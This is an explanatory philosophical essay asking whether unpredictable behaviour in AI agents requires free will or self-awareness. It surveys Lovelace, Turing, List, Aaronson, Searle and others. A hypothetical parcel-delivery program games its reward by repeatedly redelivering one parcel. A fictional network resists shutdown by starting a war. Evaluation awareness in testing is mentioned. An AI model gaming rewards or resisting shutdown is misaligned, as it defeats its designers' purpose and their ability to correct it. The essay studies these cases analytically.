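# Whether Free Will or Self-Awareness Is Needed for Unpredictable Behaviour in Artificial Agents

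## What the question asks and where it comes from

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or an AI system that books flights. People have argued since the 1840s about whether such agents can do anything their makers did not foresee. A common assumption is that unpredictable behaviour requires free will or self-awareness. On this view, people can surprise us because they make choices and are aware of themselves, while a machine that lacks both abilities can only carry out its program.

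The assumption has a reassuring form and a fearful one. Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, expressed the reassuring form in *Science* in 1960, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a present-day version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as one of two opposite positions. On this view, developers will train AI models to do what people ask, so it is absurd to imagine a model doing something dangerous unprompted,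 just as nobody expects a robot vacuum cleaner to go rogue.

In the fearful version of this idea, a machine obeys until it becomes self-aware, and then it rebels. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer network becomes self-aware, its operators try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war. Some of this vocabulary now appears in the news. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for the magazine *Fortune*, Ahmed (2026) asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty AI models as if they were people.

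The assumption affects which machines people worry about. People who hold the reassuring form stop worrying about a machine once they find no will in it. Those who hold the fearful form watch for signs of consciousness, and may pay too little attention to a system that does damage without showing any.

### Three claims that people run together

The necessity claim is that free will or self-awareness is a precondition for unpredictable behaviour, meaning that nothing can behave unpredictably without one or the other. Jack Copeland explains the idea of a necessary condition in his introduction to a reprint of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper on whether machines can think. He notes that breathing spontaneously is sufficient for being alive but not necessary, since someone on a ventilator can be alive without it.

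The contribution claim is the weaker claim that free will or self-awareness makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict, though other things may do so too. The evidence claim is that a machine doing something nobody foresaw is a sign that it has free will or awareness.

The necessity claim is false if even one unpredictable system plainly has neither free will nor self-awareness, however many others have both. Such a system would not refute the contribution claim, just as accidents on dry roads don't show that ice never causes accidents.

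The strict version of the evidence claim, that any unpredictable behaviour proves a mind is at work, is equivalent to the necessity claim, so the same counterexample refutes it. The counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that certain kinds of surprising behaviour make a mind somewhat more likely. Turing doubted that behaviour could show whether even people have free will. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, he suggested that either our feeling of free will is an illusion, or we really have free will but "there is no way of telling from our behaviour that this is so".

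### What "unpredictable" means

Whether behaviour is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it, what information and computing power they have, and what exactly they are trying to predict. Behaviour is unpredictable for a given predictor if they cannot predict it better than some stated baseline with those resources.

Whether a fair die is predictable depends on the question asked. Someone who knows only that the die is fair can expect to guess the next face correctly just one time in six, but can predict the average of many throws quite accurately. A single throw has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(35/12), or about 1.71. The average of *n* independent throws has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.71/√*n*, which is about 0.054 for 1,000 throws. The average of 1,000 throws will therefore lie within 0.1 of 3.5 about 94 times in 100.

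More information can make even the next face of a die easier to predict. Someone with a recording of the die's position and spin as it left the hand, and a good physical model of the die and the table, could in principle guess correctly more than one time in six. Computing power is a separate limit on prediction. A formula for pi is enough to determine its trillionth decimal digit, but people without a machine to run the formula will guess that digit correctly only about one time in ten.

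The baseline matters most when the behaviour is rare. If an assistant program deletes the wrong file once in every 1,000 jobs, a forecaster who always answers "no deletion" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never predicts a deletion. A method predicts the deletions only if it does better than that constant answer.

### Free will, awareness and autonomy

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system, together with its laws, fixes every later state. Predictability concerns what someone can work out about those later states. Mathematicians have proved that several kinds of deterministic system can be unpredictable.

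Philosophers use "free will" for two different powers. Libertarian free will is the power to choose in a way that prior causes do not settle. If anyone has it, determinism is false. Compatibilist free will is the capacity to choose and act for one's own reasons, and its defenders hold that people could have it even if determinism is true. Philosophers still disagree about which of these, if either, people have. Even complete knowledge of prior causes would not be enough to predict a libertarian choice with certainty, whereas a person who acts consistently for reasons that others know is often easy to predict.

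"Self-awareness" is ambiguous too. Sometimes it means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Sometimes it means only self-knowledge, a system's capacity to represent and report facts about its own states, dispositions or circumstances, whether or not it has experience. A laptop that displays its remaining battery charge has a little self-knowledge, though hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. Turing (1950) was referring to self-knowledge when he wrote that a machine "undoubtedly can be its own subject matter". He suggested that such a machine could help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of alterations to its own structure. One form of self-knowledge, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has become important in testing AI models. A model has evaluation awareness when it represents that someone is testing it.

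In engineering, autonomy ordinarily means acting over many steps without a human directing each one. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense because it changes lanes unaided, though the passenger decides where to go. In a stronger sense, autonomy means choosing one's own final goals, which the car does not do.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

A well-known early version of the reassuring form comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed, and added long notes of her own. She opened one note by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

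Lovelace's remark concerns where the ideas come from, not who can foresee the results. She did not write that the engine's results would never surprise anyone, and her notes recommend it for work that people could not do reliably. Her example is the moon's motion, for which several astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients by hand; only 101 of these agreed exactly in sign and size. An engine that settled the disagreement would have printed figures that nobody could have been sure of beforehand.

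The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went further in 1887. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes him as writing that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative", and cannot find its own problems. He was objecting that machines lack autonomy in the stronger sense, but a machine without it could still behave in ways that none of its users could predict.

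In 1950, Turing considered two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. He preferred the second version, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", which he could check against experience. He denied it: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he calculated too little or too hastily. For example, he would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

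Turing expected critics to reply that his surprise at a machine's behaviour came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that this changes the subject from surprise to consciousness, and that being surprised by a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He attributed the critics' view to the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Someone can know every instruction in a program and still have to work out, step by step, what the program will do.

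Turing's paper also bears on Samuel's exception for malfunctions. Turing separated errors of functioning, in which part of the machine breaks, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples will sometimes make errors of conclusion, so it can go wrong unexpectedly without malfunctioning.

Turing's testimony that machines surprised him is rather weak evidence against the necessity claim, though. An engineer who hurries and forgets an assumption predicts poorly, and a careful colleague might have foreseen the result.

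### The Manchester program

Later in the same paper, Turing gave a harder case in answer to a different argument, that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does. He replied that failing to find the laws behind some behaviour does not show that there are none. As an illustration, he described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine produced another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

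An observer could not compile a full table of inputs and replies, because there are about 10¹⁶ possible inputs and, at two seconds each, the table would take more than 600 million years. The observer would have to infer the rule. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, read the passage as a bet that this would take at least a thousand years, and consider how much modern tools would help. An investigator who could measure the electrical charge on components inside the computer as it ran could rule out many candidate rules. A supercomputer can test thousands of candidates a second, whereas an engineer in 1950 had to work through each one. Even so, Thwaites and colleagues argue, the investigator might need to test more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. A good investigator would not search blindly, though, so that number is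 weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. Turing also names nobody who accepted the challenge, so the evidence that it is difficult is largely his word. His claim is still believable, because modern cryptography depends on short programs whose output an outsider cannot predict.

Nobody supposes that a program of this size chose anything, felt anything or represented any facts about itself. Turing also presents it as deterministic. Yet an observer who sees only the numbers going in and coming out cannot predict its behaviour, so it is a counterexample to the claim that unpredictable behaviour requires free will or self-awareness.

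Lovelace's defender could answer that the unpredictability lay in what outsiders did not know, since Turing wrote the program and could read it, or run a second copy and have any reply in two seconds. This is correct, so any claim of unpredictability has to specify the predictor. But it helps the reassuring form less than it seems to, because most people who deal with a machine did not write its program, and even those who did may not foresee what it will do. In the 1951 radio talk, Turing agreed that a machine in working order can only do what we order it to do, but he denied that we therefore know what we have ordered.

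Two of Turing's colleagues spoke in the same BBC series, and Jones (2004) compares their views in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, accepted Lovelace's dictum and held that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, professor of mathematics at Manchester, had reservations, because a program of moderate length can lead to operations so complex that its own author cannot predict their course. In Jones's analysis of Turing's position, the disagreement concerns the difference between determinism and prediction. A program and its data fix the final state, but there may still be no one who can say in advance what it will be.

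The defender's second and better answer is that surprising people is not the same as originating something. The Manchester program turned numbers into other numbers because Turing had arranged for it to do so. A strict critic could demand that a machine give a different response from the one somebody had carefully calculated in advance, with no chance event or breakdown to explain the difference, and no deterministic machine could do that. Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something whenever its program led to an interesting result he had not anticipated, but this is a proposal about how to use the word "originate". Lovelace's sentence can be accepted as a remark about origins, but the popular inference from it, that a machine without a will cannot surprise us, does not follow.

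### Language models and agents

Hartree and Samuel were thinking of machines whose every instruction had been written by a person. Many AI systems in use today are language models, which developers build differently. The basic idea behind language models goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used the statistics of letter and word sequences to produce approximations to English. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, he did this without a computer, taking his samples from random pages of books.

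A modern language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network processes a vast quantity of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers usually add a stage of training by reward, which strengthens whatever led to answers that people or automatic checks scored highly. Turing experimented with a simple version of reward and punishment, and noted that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". To produce an answer, the software repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, so the same question can receive different answers. Developers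 can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. An agent is now usually a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model's output includes commands, such as a web search or a change to a file, and the program carries them out and feeds the results back to the model as new text until the task is done or someone stops it. This makes the system autonomous in the ordinary engineering sense, though a person still sets the task. Developers specify each step of the training but do not choose the individual weights, and they generally have to run the finished model to find out what it will do.

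## Philosophical arguments about free will and predictability

Many people feel that a choice anyone could have foreseen was not really free. If they are right, free will requires unpredictability. This would not show that unpredictable behaviour requires free will, just as the fact that snow requires cold weather does not show that it snows whenever the weather is cold.

### The roulette wheel

A roulette wheel is a simple test for any theory of free will that might support the claim that unpredictability requires free will. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and gamblers who bet on a single number win only about one spin in 37. The wheel has no goals and considers no options. If it lacks free will under a given theory, then the claim is false under that theory, because the wheel is unpredictable without free will.

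The wheel, like a die, would be easier to predict with a good recording of the throw. But on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, physicists can give the odds that a particular radium atom will decay within a year, and no measurement would let them predict when it will.

In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing noted that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a computer's program completely determines what it does. He thought that a machine built to imitate a brain must at least appear to have free will, and suggested making its behaviour depend on "something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium". He added that such a random element was unnecessary, because engineers can easily design machines that look quite random to anyone who does not know how they work. The philosopher Proudfoot quotes a 1948 report in which Turing explained one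 way to do this, which is to take a machine that makes its choices by throwing dice and replace the dice with the digits of pi. The machine's choices look just as irregular, though it is now deterministic.

Turing did not think that randomness gives a machine free will. In 1950 he noted that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". Proudfoot suggests this is because a machine with a roulette wheel inside could have behaved differently only if the wheel had stopped somewhere else, and the machine does not control where the wheel stops.

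On Proudfoot's reading, though, Turing closely linked surprise and free will. He called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot argues that he thought of free will the same way, so that something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. She compares this with colour, since an object can be red although none of its particles is. For a learning machine, the normal observer is a teacher who trains it without knowing its inner workings and is sometimes surprised by what it does. Copeland reads Turing more cautiously, as holding only that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate a free agent.

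Even if Proudfoot is right, this does not support the claim that free will is necessary for unpredictable behaviour. A roulette wheel can surprise gamblers without appearing free to any of them. And if a machine's surprising behaviour did make it appear free, it would count as free because it had surprised people. Nobody could then use a machine's lack of free will to show that it will never surprise us, because they would need to know whether it would surprise us before they could know that it lacked free will.

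### Choices that prior causes do not settle

Libertarians have the most obvious reason to link free will with unpredictability. Robert Kane, one of the best-known recent libertarians, held that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. He thought people exercise this power through "self-forming actions", the choices by which they help make themselves who they are. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) takes up Kane's suggestion that people exercise this freedom only occasionally and otherwise run "on autopilot". Aaronson adds that self-forming actions may be common in youth and rare later, as people become set in their ways.

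Nobody could be certain of a self-forming action beforehand, but someone who knew the person's past might still predict it well. If someone's past leaves them 95 per cent likely to admit a mistake, a forecaster who always predicts an admission in such cases will be right about 19 times in 20. A person acting out of habit might also be completely predictable for years and still be able to make a self-forming choice later.

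Kane's account does not make free will necessary for unpredictability either. On his account, an agent with free will must be the source of its own ends. A radium atom has no ends, so it has no free will, yet the time of its decay is undetermined and cannot be predicted. Libertarians need this distinction between free and merely undetermined events because critics often object that an undetermined choice would be mere luck. A libertarian who counted every undetermined event as free would have no answer to that objection.

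Some libertarians go further and deny that free will has much to do with unpredictability. In *Uncomputability and free will*, the physicists Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) define free will as the power to choose against odds or compulsions. In their model, an agent is influenced by constraints, such as instincts and desires, and by guidance from its understanding of what each choice would mean. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent can follow its guidance when the two conflict. If guidance favours a good act and the constraints favour an evil one, the agent does good with probability α. They describe a Saint, for whom α is 1, and a Conscientious Criminal, for whom it is 0.5.

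A forecaster who knows α and always bets on the likelier act will be right with probability α or 1 − α, whichever is larger. The forecaster is therefore always right about the Saint (α = 1) and about an agent with no free will (α = 0), but right only half the time about the Criminal (α = 1/2). The hardest agents to predict are those with a middling amount of free will. This result follows from how Nayakar and Srikanth define their terms and is not a finding about people. They also place the will outside physics and concede that no experiment could detect it. But their model shows that a libertarian can consistently hold that the freest agent is perfectly predictable.

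### Acting for reasons

Compatibilists have less reason to want free choices to be unpredictable. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that the kinds of free will worth wanting do not involve mysterious powers. He later described free will as an evolved capacity that helps people deal flexibly with complicated surroundings. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and reportedly said he could not do otherwise. Anyone who knew Luther's convictions might have predicted his refusal, but Dennett still regarded it as free because Luther was its author.

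Dennett also treated one kind of predictability as a mark of agency. To take the intentional stance is to predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. For example, we can predict that a commuter who wants to get to work and believes that the trains have stopped will look for a bus. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but ascribing beliefs and goals to it does not help anyone predict where the ball will land, so on Dennett's account it is a poor candidate for agency, let alone free will.

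### List's three conditions

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, develops Dennett's approach into a test for artificial systems. List is a philosopher at LMU Munich, and the journal *Synthese* has accepted the paper. He argues that anything which meets three conditions has free will:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states.
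- **Alternative possibilities:** there is more than one course of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote in a committee. His intention to vote yes makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. A reflex fails this test because it does not depend on what the person intends.

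A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker does not. List does not require that people break the laws of nature or control everything that formed their character. He points out that if courts required that, they could never hold anyone responsible.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that chooses between options and controls what it does. He treats the success of such an explanation as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as what agency consists in. A driving licence is evidence in the same sense, since it indicates that someone can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. List also insists on alternative possibilities, which Dennett did not always do. He thinks Luther, for example, could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning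 his values, which he was not prepared to do.

List uses an everyday case to argue that free people can be predictable. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders a non-alcoholic one whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends know this and can predict his order. He still faces a choice each time, and the choice is up to him. His friends can predict it because he chooses for reasons they understand.

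The example is convincing, at least for compatibilist free will, but it doesn't show that predictability is a sign of freedom. On List's account, acting from compulsion is unfree, and an observer may find a compulsive gambler as easy to predict as a man who never orders wine. We have to know why someone is predictable before we can conclude anything about their free will.

### Two possible futures in a deterministic system

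List's second condition seems to exclude any AI system that runs on deterministic algorithms. If the system's state at each moment fixes what it does next, it only ever has one course of action open to it. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

Suppose a system has four detailed states, or micro-states. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4. An observer who can tell all four apart can predict the system perfectly. A second observer has coarser instruments, which show states 1 and 2 as A, state 3 as B and state 4 as C. This observer finds that A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C. Two futures are therefore possible given A but only one given the micro-state, although the system is the same under both descriptions.

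In List's view, agency belongs to the coarser level of description. Many different patterns of activity in a brain or computer could amount to the same belief or goal. When we ask whether an agent could have done otherwise, we are asking what was possible given its beliefs, goals and circumstances, not given the exact state of every neuron or logic gate. A system built from deterministic parts can therefore have real alternatives as an agent.

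The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2012), in *The Free Will Function*, rejects this kind of reasoning. She argues that large-scale laws follow from small-scale ones, so if the small-scale laws are deterministic, the large-scale ones must be too. The four-state system is a counterexample to that step, because its detailed rule is deterministic and the rule for A is not. Hossenfelder could reply that the second observer is merely ignorant, because anyone who learns that the system is in state 1 knows that B will follow and C was never going to happen. List would answer that we cannot explain what people do without describing them as choosing between options, and that this is a good reason to accept that the options are real. Someone who thinks that only the most detailed description shows what is really possible will not accept this, and it is hard to see what experiment could decide between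 the two views.

We do not need to decide this to answer questions about prediction, because an agent can have alternatives in List's sense and still be highly predictable. Suppose that, of every 100 times the instruments show A, the system is in state 1 on 99 and in state 2 on one. The second observer can then predict B each time and be right 99 times in 100, although C remains possible.

A roulette wheel also has alternatives at the coarser level, because throws that look identical to the croupier can end in different pockets. So alternative possibilities alone are not enough for free will. List can exclude the wheel only because it fails his other two conditions. It has no beliefs or goals, so none can affect where the ball lands.

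### The chess computer

A chess computer is a harder case for List. It considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on a mathematical function, which we could call its goal. List finds it counterintuitive that so simple a machine should have free will, even though its way of picking moves sounds like an agent choosing between options. He points out that we can also describe the computer as a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board. This description includes no choices or goals and seems to explain the computer's behaviour equally well. List ascribes free will only when treating a system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. He therefore does not ascribe it to the chess computer or to a thermostat.

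List does not discuss whether chess computers are predictable, but a strong one is unpredictable to its opponents. Even its programmers may lose to it regularly, which would hardly happen if they could foresee its moves. If List is right that a chess computer lacks free will, it is a better counterexample to the necessity claim than the roulette wheel, because it produces good moves that its programmers did not expect.

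The philosopher John Maier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023) that an agent has free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses between them. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, appears to do this, and Maier takes the appearance as evidence, though not proof, that it has free will. He makes the same argument for dolphins. To the objection that a programmed system has no options, he replies that this is true of a pocket calculator, which can only answer 8 to 4 + 4, but that AlphaZero relies on trained neural networks and may reply differently to the same opening move. Varied replies can't show that AlphaZero chooses, since a roulette wheel's results also vary, so Maier's case depends mainly on the appearance of deliberation.

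List allows that we could ascribe free will to an AI system, as we do to people, if it is so complex that we cannot in practice explain it without mentioning beliefs and goals. An awkward consequence of this policy is that being hard to predict from its mechanism would be part of the case for saying that a system has free will. Meteorologists cannot track every molecule in a storm either, but that is no reason to ascribe goals to the storm, so explanations in terms of beliefs and goals must also succeed.

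### Language-model agents

Unlike List, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, claims that some existing AI systems have free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* summarises a 2025 paper in which he applied the same three conditions to two agents that use language models. The agents were Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela concluded that both have what he calls functional free will because they meet all three conditions, and that the result applies broadly to current agents of this type.

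Martela says that we need to assume agents such as Voyager have free will in order to understand them and predict their behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of the common assumption that free will makes behaviour unpredictable. For example, if Voyager has the goal of mining diamonds and has recorded that it lacks the iron pickaxe this requires, an observer can predict that it will look for iron without knowing anything about the billions of weights in its language model.

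This is good evidence that such explanations are useful. Whether it is also evidence of free will depends on how much we can infer from their usefulness. Maier is more cautious about this than Martela, noting that we can usefully describe marionettes and drones as making choices although they are not really agents. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but dislikes the label "functional free will" because it sounds like a lesser kind of free will.

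Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran argue in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that List's three conditions are necessary for free will but not sufficient. In their view, a system that meets them has only functional autonomy, meaning that it is autonomous in the engineering sense but its goals are fixed. They think strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. Following Kane, they argue that a goal coded by a developer does not originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. They also hold that caring about values requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, which they say no current AI system has. Whether acting on one's own requires consciousness is a separate dispute.

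The Sharif paper raises the concern that developers will escape blame by saying that the system decided. This is reasonable as a concern about how companies might use List's theory, but weak as an objection to the theory itself, because List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought. The paper's point about the origin of goals is stronger, because none of List's conditions concerns where an agent's goals came from. But even if that point is right, unpredictability does not require strong free will. A delivery robot that cannot revise its goals might still take a route that nobody expected.

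### Perfect prediction

Some writers hold that free will requires unpredictability. List cites two works that raise this idea in connection with AI, *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) by Krausová and Hazan and *The Free Will Algorithm* (2025) by Hadley. Hossenfelder and Aaronson explain the idea in more detail.

Hossenfelder starts from the idea that a free agent can do something that nobody except the agent could have predicted, even in principle. If unpredictability in practice were enough, she remarks, we would have to ask whether the planets had free will before Kepler discovered the laws of their motion. She adds that a free action must not follow inevitably from all the information available beforehand, which rules out determinism. She also requires that it not result from a fundamentally random process, because nobody thinks that a block of radioactive material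 has free will.

Hossenfelder tries to show that an action can be neither determined by the past nor random. She imagines an agent who repeatedly chooses between ten options, numbered 0 to 9, by reading the digits of a number backwards. If the number were pi and the agent began at the seventh decimal place, the choices would be 6, 2, 9, 5 and so on. In her example the number is unknown, the starting point is very far along in it, and nothing in the earlier history of the universe contains or causes the sequence. The choices are not random, because the number fixes them, but no information from the past would be enough to predict them. Hossenfelder does not suggest that people really work like this, only that the idea is coherent.

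Hossenfelder's example resembles Turing's machine that chooses by the digits of pi. If an engineer stored her sequence in a computer and had the computer read it out, an onlooker without access to the memory would see the same choices and find them just as hard to predict. But the computer would not have free will by her definition, because its choices would follow from information that already existed. On her view, a machine can be unpredictable to everyone who deals with it and still lack free will, because free will requires unpredictability in principle.

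Aaronson is interested in Knightian unpredictability, which is stronger than ordinary randomness. The term comes from economics and describes cases where we cannot reliably work out even the probabilities. Radioactive decay does not qualify, because physicists know the odds. Aaronson thinks the weather probably does not qualify either, since forecasters can arguably give accurate probabilities even though the atmosphere is chaotic. He tends to see Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will but does not claim it is sufficient.

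Aaronson's main argument imagines a machine that predicts all of Alice's future choices, or gives exact probabilities for any that are undetermined. Alice can read the predictions afterwards and check that they were right. Aaronson accepts that Alice could have free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws, but not in one where someone had actually built this machine. If a machine could predict everything she did, he asks, why not admit that we fully understand how she works? He suspects that a machine that predicted her dinner orders and choice of socks but regularly missed her most important decisions would leave most people's belief in their own freedom basically intact. He considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could build the perfect machine.

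List's restaurant example suggests a reply. The machine might predict Alice's choices correctly because it calculates what her reasons will lead her to do, and it would make different predictions if her reasons were different. Its success would not show that her reasons make no difference, just as the success of List's friends does not show that his dislike of alcohol makes no difference. This seems to me a good defence of compatibilist free will. It will not satisfy a libertarian who needs the past to leave Alice's choice open, although even Kane's view does not quite match Aaronson's. If the past left Alice exactly 60 per cent likely to accept a job, her choice would be undetermined, as Kane requires, but the machine could give the correct odds and Aaronson would count the choice as predicted.

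Aaronson also considers what he thinks is the most serious objection aimed specifically at his theory. It involves a deterministic AI program that converses as well as a person does and breaks ties between equally good replies by using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's movements are unpredictable in the Knightian sense, then so are some of the program's replies. But it would be absurd to say that the program gains a capacity for freedom when someone connects the gerbil and loses that capacity when someone disconnects it. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is best seen as part of the program's surroundings, because someone could replace it with another source of noise and leave the program unchanged. In a brain, the noise and the thinking may be impossible to separate, though he admits that nobody knows whether they are. If his reply works, the program can be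 unpredictable even in this very strong sense without being free.

### If nobody has free will

Sceptics about free will, such as the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky and the philosopher Derk Pereboom, think that people lack what all these theories credit them with. As List describes their view, what we call a free choice is no more under our control than a reflex, because everything we do results from a physical system developing according to the laws of nature. List replies that law and the social sciences could not do without the idea that people make choices. Without it, we would have to explain voting the way physicists explain the spread of heat.

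If sceptics are right that nobody has free will, the claim that unpredictable behaviour requires it is hard to defend. People often do things that nobody who knew them expected, and each of these surprises would be a case of unpredictable behaviour without free will. Samuel argued that his opponents had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. A sceptic can accept that it is an illusion, and then has no reason to think that a lack of free will makes machines less surprising than people.

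The theories disagree about whether free will requires unpredictability, but none of them implies that unpredictability requires free will.

| Account | Does free will require unpredictability? | Does unpredictability require free will? |
|---|---|---|
| Kane (libertarian) | Partly: nobody could predict a self-forming action with certainty | No |
| Nayakar and Srikanth (libertarian) | No | No |
| Dennett (compatibilist) | No | No |
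| List (alternatives at the level of agency) | No | No |
| Hossenfelder | Yes, in principle | No |
| Aaronson | Yes: even the odds must be unknowable | No |
| Sapolsky and Pereboom (sceptics) | No actual cases, since nobody has free will | No |

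## Philosophical arguments that acting on one's own requires consciousness

The other supposed precondition for unpredictable behaviour is self-awareness. A roulette wheel is unpredictable without it, but cannot form a plan. Several philosophers and scientists argue that a machine without consciousness or a self cannot act on its own at all. If they are right, machines may be incapable of the surprises people fear most.

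The conclusion that a machine "cannot act on its own" could mean that it will never do certain things, or only that "acting" is the wrong word for what it does. One way to tell which is meant is to ask whether accepting the conclusion would change someone's predictions about the machine's behaviour.

### A program that delivers the same parcel again and again

Suppose a company is training a program to play a parcel-delivery game. The program drives a van to 20 houses and earns 10 points each time it puts a parcel down on a doorstep. The designers expect a good player to deliver all 20 parcels in a ten-minute round and score 200. Early in training, when the program moves more or less at random, it happens to pick up a parcel it has just delivered and put it down again, and the game awards another 10 points. Training strengthens behaviour that raises the score. Soon the program stays at one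 house, dropping the same parcel every five seconds, and scores almost 1,200.

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why this happens. Suppose a system maximises a quantity that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe a situation. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the parcel game, the score depends on the number of drop-offs and not on the number of customers served, so the system ends up serving only one customer.

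On a functional account of goals, the program's goal is whatever outcome systematically steers its behaviour. The designers can test what that outcome is by putting obstacles in the program's way. If they park a car in front of the doorstep, a program that had only memorised a series of movements would drive into the car. If the program instead starts again at another house, and keeps finding ways to repeat the drop-off whatever they block, then repeated drop-offs are its goal in the functional sense.

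This account is enough for predicting the program, but it may seem too broad because it also covers a river that flows round a boulder to the sea. List's narrower definition of a desire excludes the river because the river does not represent the sea as a target. MIRI treats the word "goal" as a convenient shorthand for the outcomes a system tends to produce, and anyone who dislikes the word can avoid it.

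### Searle on real motives

John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, gave the best-known argument that computers have no motives of their own. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much cleverer than people might destroy us. Searle replied that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Together with premises from his earlier work, his argument is roughly this:

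1. Every mental state is either conscious or capable of becoming conscious.
2. Motives, beliefs and desires are mental states, so a system that could never be conscious has none.
3. Running a program is never enough by itself to give a system a mind, and running programs is all that a computer does.
4. A computer therefore has no real motives, and cannot set out on its own to destroy anyone.

The premise about consciousness comes from an earlier book by Searle, as summarized by a reviewer for The New York Review of Books. Searle (1980) defended the premise about programs in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters with others. People outside might take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer likewise understands none of the symbols it handles.

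Searle later added that computation is not even a physical feature of the machine. As Preston explains the argument, computation consists in assigning 0s and 1s to physical states, and this assignment is always relative to whoever makes it. A circuit has voltages whether or not anyone is looking, but they count as symbols only because people treat them as symbols. Even if this is right, the voltages in a real delivery van's computer would still turn its wheels.

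Philosophers dispute all these premises, but even if they are true, Searle could agree that the parcel program will go on dropping the same parcel. He would deny that it wants points or is playing a game at all. In his view, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing, whereas Kasparov was conscious that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen.

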